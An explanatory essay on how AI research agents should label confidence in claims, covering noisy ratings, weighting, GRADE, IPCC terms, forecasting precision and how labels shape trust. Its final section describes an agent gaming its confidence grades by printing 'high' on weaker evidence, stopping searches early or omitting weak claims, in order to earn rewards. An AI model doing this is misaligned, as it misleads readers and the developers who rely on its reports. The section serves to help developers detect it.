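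The ratings themselves are noisy. If each of A's ratings could be wrong by one level, its score could be anywhere from 60% (2, 3 and 4) to 93% (4, 5 and 5, since 5 is the maximum). Three errors in the same direction are unlikely, but if each rating has only a 50% chance of being right, and is otherwise equally likely to be one level too high or too low, the score for a claim in the middle of the scale has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Trained people often differ by a level, and a model's answer can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found this effect in the confidence that models state, though less so in larger models.

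Adding the ratings also assumes that all the steps on the scale are the same size, an assumption Mercuri and colleagues questioned in GRADE's case. Here, A and B tie only because the developer spaced the levels evenly. Each claim has one 5, which cancels out, leaving a 3 and a 4 for A and a 2 and a 5 for B. A would score higher than B if the step from 2 to 3 were larger than the step from 4 to 5, and lower if it were smaller.

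The weights are a further choice, and several sets look reasonable:

| Weights (reliability, coverage, freshness) | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 74% | 88% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 86% | 70% |

Taking an average is also a choice, and it lets a strong rating make up for a weak one. If the legislature repealed the consent statute last month, the claim that it is in force is false, but it might still get ratings of 5, 5 and 1, which average 73%. Using the lowest rating instead would give A 60% and B 40%.

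The choice of scoring system can change a medical review's estimate of how well a drug works. In 1999, researchers used 25 published quality scales to sort trials of a blood-thinning drug into high and low quality. The drug's relative risk in the "high-quality" trials ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the scale. The researchers advised reviewers to assess the relevant features of a trial individually rather than rely on a total score.

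Even with perfect ratings and agreed weights, a developer could not assume that 80% of claims labeled "80%" hold up without checking, because such numbers can be far off. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small language models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters is nearly maximal more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The leading models are much larger and probably do better, but a developer has to measure how well confidence matches accuracy for each agent.

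More raters would reduce the noise but would not fix the weights or the spacing of the levels. Checking outcomes could help with both, because a developer with enough checked claims could estimate how much each rating really contributes.

### A label from a real research log

*The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It* describes a research method that combines nine intelligence and scientific frameworks and has been turned into a prompt for an AI system. Its author publishes a log of the claims investigated with this method. An entry from March 2026 examines the claim that GRADE separates the quality of evidence from the strength of recommendations and has four levels, five reasons for rating down and three for rating up. The claim is rated "Almost certain (95-99%)", with "High" confidence in the assessment.

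The 95% to 99% range matches the US intelligence guidelines' definition of "almost certain". It usefully defines the label, but the entry includes no record showing that claims with this label turn out to be true that often.

Whether this claim is true depends on the version of GRADE. The 2013 handbook has three reasons for rating up, but Core GRADE, published the year before the log entry, has two. The entry lists updates to GRADE since 2008 as missing evidence but describes their effect as minor. A reader could find the problem by looking through the list of gaps, but would have no reason to look if they saw only "95-99%".

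Another entry rates a claim "Likely (55-80%)" and gives the verdict "Partially correct". The percentage seems to describe how much of the claim is right rather than the chance that it is true.

### Vague words mislead too

Replacing numbers with words causes other problems. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good.

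The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to avoid such misunderstandings by defining its terms. In its 2007 report, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from the report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some readers saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below gives the median estimates.

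| Term | IPCC's meaning | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. Putting the numerical range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41% and worked better than putting it in a separate table. The results for the two negative terms may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had rewritten some of those sentences with double negatives, such as "unlikely that" something "will not" happen.

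A later study in 24 countries found similar results. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that readers' opinions about the climate may have influenced their estimates.

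GRADE's standard wording, such as "likely" and "may", probably has the same weakness because it comes without numbers. One manager could read "may have an important benefit" as a 30% chance and another as 60%. Adding a range would make the meaning clear, but nobody has measured what the range should be.

### What rounding costs

Scales with few levels can also lose information. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence services. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had only a few levels to choose from, and checked how much less accurate the forecasts became.

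They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table shows how much rounding worsened the score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven levels | Three levels | Two levels |
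|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters" (the top 2% each year) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, but their percentage losses look dramatic partly because their errors were already small. With three levels, a forecast of 98% becomes 83%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.028, which is 70 times as large but still small.

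Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but in geopolitical forecasting, too few categories make forecasts less accurate. The finding is good evidence against the view that subjective numbers are worthless, because even untrained people's forecasts contained information that would be lost with only three levels.

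The forecasting results give less support to printing "83%" beside an agent's claim. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, so the forecasters seldom drew such fine distinctions. Their forecasts could also be scored, because the events soon happened or didn't. An evidence grade isn't a probability. An agent with no track record is also probably closer to the untrained forecasters, who lost almost no accuracy with seven levels.

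*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) proposes keeping the exact number and stating its resilience, meaning how much it would probably change with more information. Rounding a risk of 12% down to 10% puts an error of one sixth into every later calculation that uses it. This is a good reason for an agent to store the unrounded number and round only what it shows the reader. But the stored number still has to mean something, and keeping every decimal of a weighted average of ratings doesn't make it a probability.

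### How labels change readers' trust

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or the dose of a drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The researchers assigned confidence labels at random, so a wrong answer could be labelled high-confidence.

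People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect answers 3.62. So a meaningless label affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, although both effects were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust, but they lost more trust in the chatbot after a wrong answer if its label had shown high confidence.

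The same team interviewed eight people and found that they disagreed about what 85% confidence means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or matched the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Most preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the experiment, however, people trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with a "high" or "low" label.

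Colour coding meant to make readers look more closely may also have unintended effects. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 people in which some saw AI search results with uncertain passages highlighted in orange, and sometimes confident passages in green. The highlighting lowered trust even when it included green, and people spent less time evaluating the results.

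In Li and Aral's experiment, unlike Ding and colleagues', references raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. One possible reason is that Ding's participants had asked their own questions and could spot an irrelevant web address by hovering over a citation. The few people who checked random citations trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10), so checking protected them from unwarranted trust.

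It is less clear whether labels improve decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedging made people less willing to accept answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites findings that phrases such as "I'm not sure" lead people to check for themselves, and that well-matched expressions of uncertainty improve performance.

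These findings are compatible if a label helps mainly when the reader can do something the AI can't. A "low" label beside the consent rule is useful to a manager who can call the hospital's lawyer, but the same label beside a technical claim about statistics may only make the manager uneasy.

### Choosing a label

An evidence profile shows several labels side by side with their reasons and doesn't merge them. For the home-monitoring claim, with the same invented details as before, it could look like this:

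| Label | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Low | Six trials, none blinded, and the benefit may be too small to matter |
| Sources | Good | Trial reports in medical journals, mostly with public funding |
| Coverage | Limited | Two databases, English queries only, four papers behind paywalls |
| Freshness | Doubtful | Patients followed 2014 to 2016, and newer drugs have since reduced readmissions |

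A profile needs no weights and assumes nothing about the spacing of levels. It takes longer to read, and reading 200 of them would be a burden. But the manager can filter the claims, for example by listing every one with doubtful freshness, and an agent can show the full profile for only the claims that matter to the decision. The ratings in a profile are as noisy as any others, so each scale should have few levels.

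Using fewer levels hides differences too small for raters to detect, but two nearly identical pieces of evidence can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The rounding study also suggests that two levels are too few even for unskilled raters. Four or five levels seem reasonable for an agent with no track record, and the developer can add more after showing that the agent can draw finer distinctions.

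Ranges make vague words clearer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which people made better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with an estimate alone. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a term's standard range when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges of their own (11 points wide instead of 23 for "very likely"), so an unjustified range would mislead readers.

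Policy Atlas gives a reason for each label so that readers can challenge the label, but many readers may take little notice of the reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system that also stated how certain it was. High certainty made them more confident. Explaining the uncertainty or the verdict made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system. Their confidence averaged 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 with or without an explanation. Reasons are probably more useful to the few readers who check the labels, such as an expert reviewer or a second AI system.

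A developer should print a percentage only if the agent has a track record for that kind of claim, and the percentage should be only as exact as the number of checked claims allows. If about 80% of claims hold up, 50 checked claims would justify printing "roughly 70% to 90%". Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 6,100 checked claims.

### When high labels earn a reward

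Training can also make labels worse. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to rate answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models consistently rated an answer higher when it came with a high confidence score than when the same answer came with a low one, even if people had rejected the answer. Those reward models are now old, but the incentive to overstate confidence could easily return. Warren and colleagues' participants also preferred high-confidence labels, so an agent trained on readers' approval could learn to print "high" more often without finding better evidence.

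Rewarding only correct answers doesn't solve this, because a confident wrong guess costs no more than a hesitant one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a Brier score to the reward. Suppose an agent's claim has a 70% chance of being right. If the agent states 70%, its average penalty is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

If it states 100%, the average penalty rises to 0.30, so honesty pays.

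*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests using the unsquared difference between the probability and the outcome as the penalty. This would reward the exaggeration that the penalty is meant to prevent. In the same example, an agent that states 70% would lose 0.42 on average, while one that states 100% would lose only 0.30.

Either penalty requires knowing whether the claim was right, and *Calibration Collapse* notes that this information is usually missing for open-ended work. A developer could have people check a random sample of claims, but an agent could still raise its grades in ways this scoring doesn't catch. It could stop searching before it finds a trial with conflicting results, leave out important claims with weak evidence, or narrow its claims until they deserve better grades but are less useful to the manager.

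A developer should track both how often the agent marks claims "high" and how often those claims hold up. If the share marked "high" doubles and those claims hold up as often as before, the agent may have become better at finding evidence or switched to easier claims. If they hold up less often, the agent is probably marking claims "high" on weaker evidence than before.
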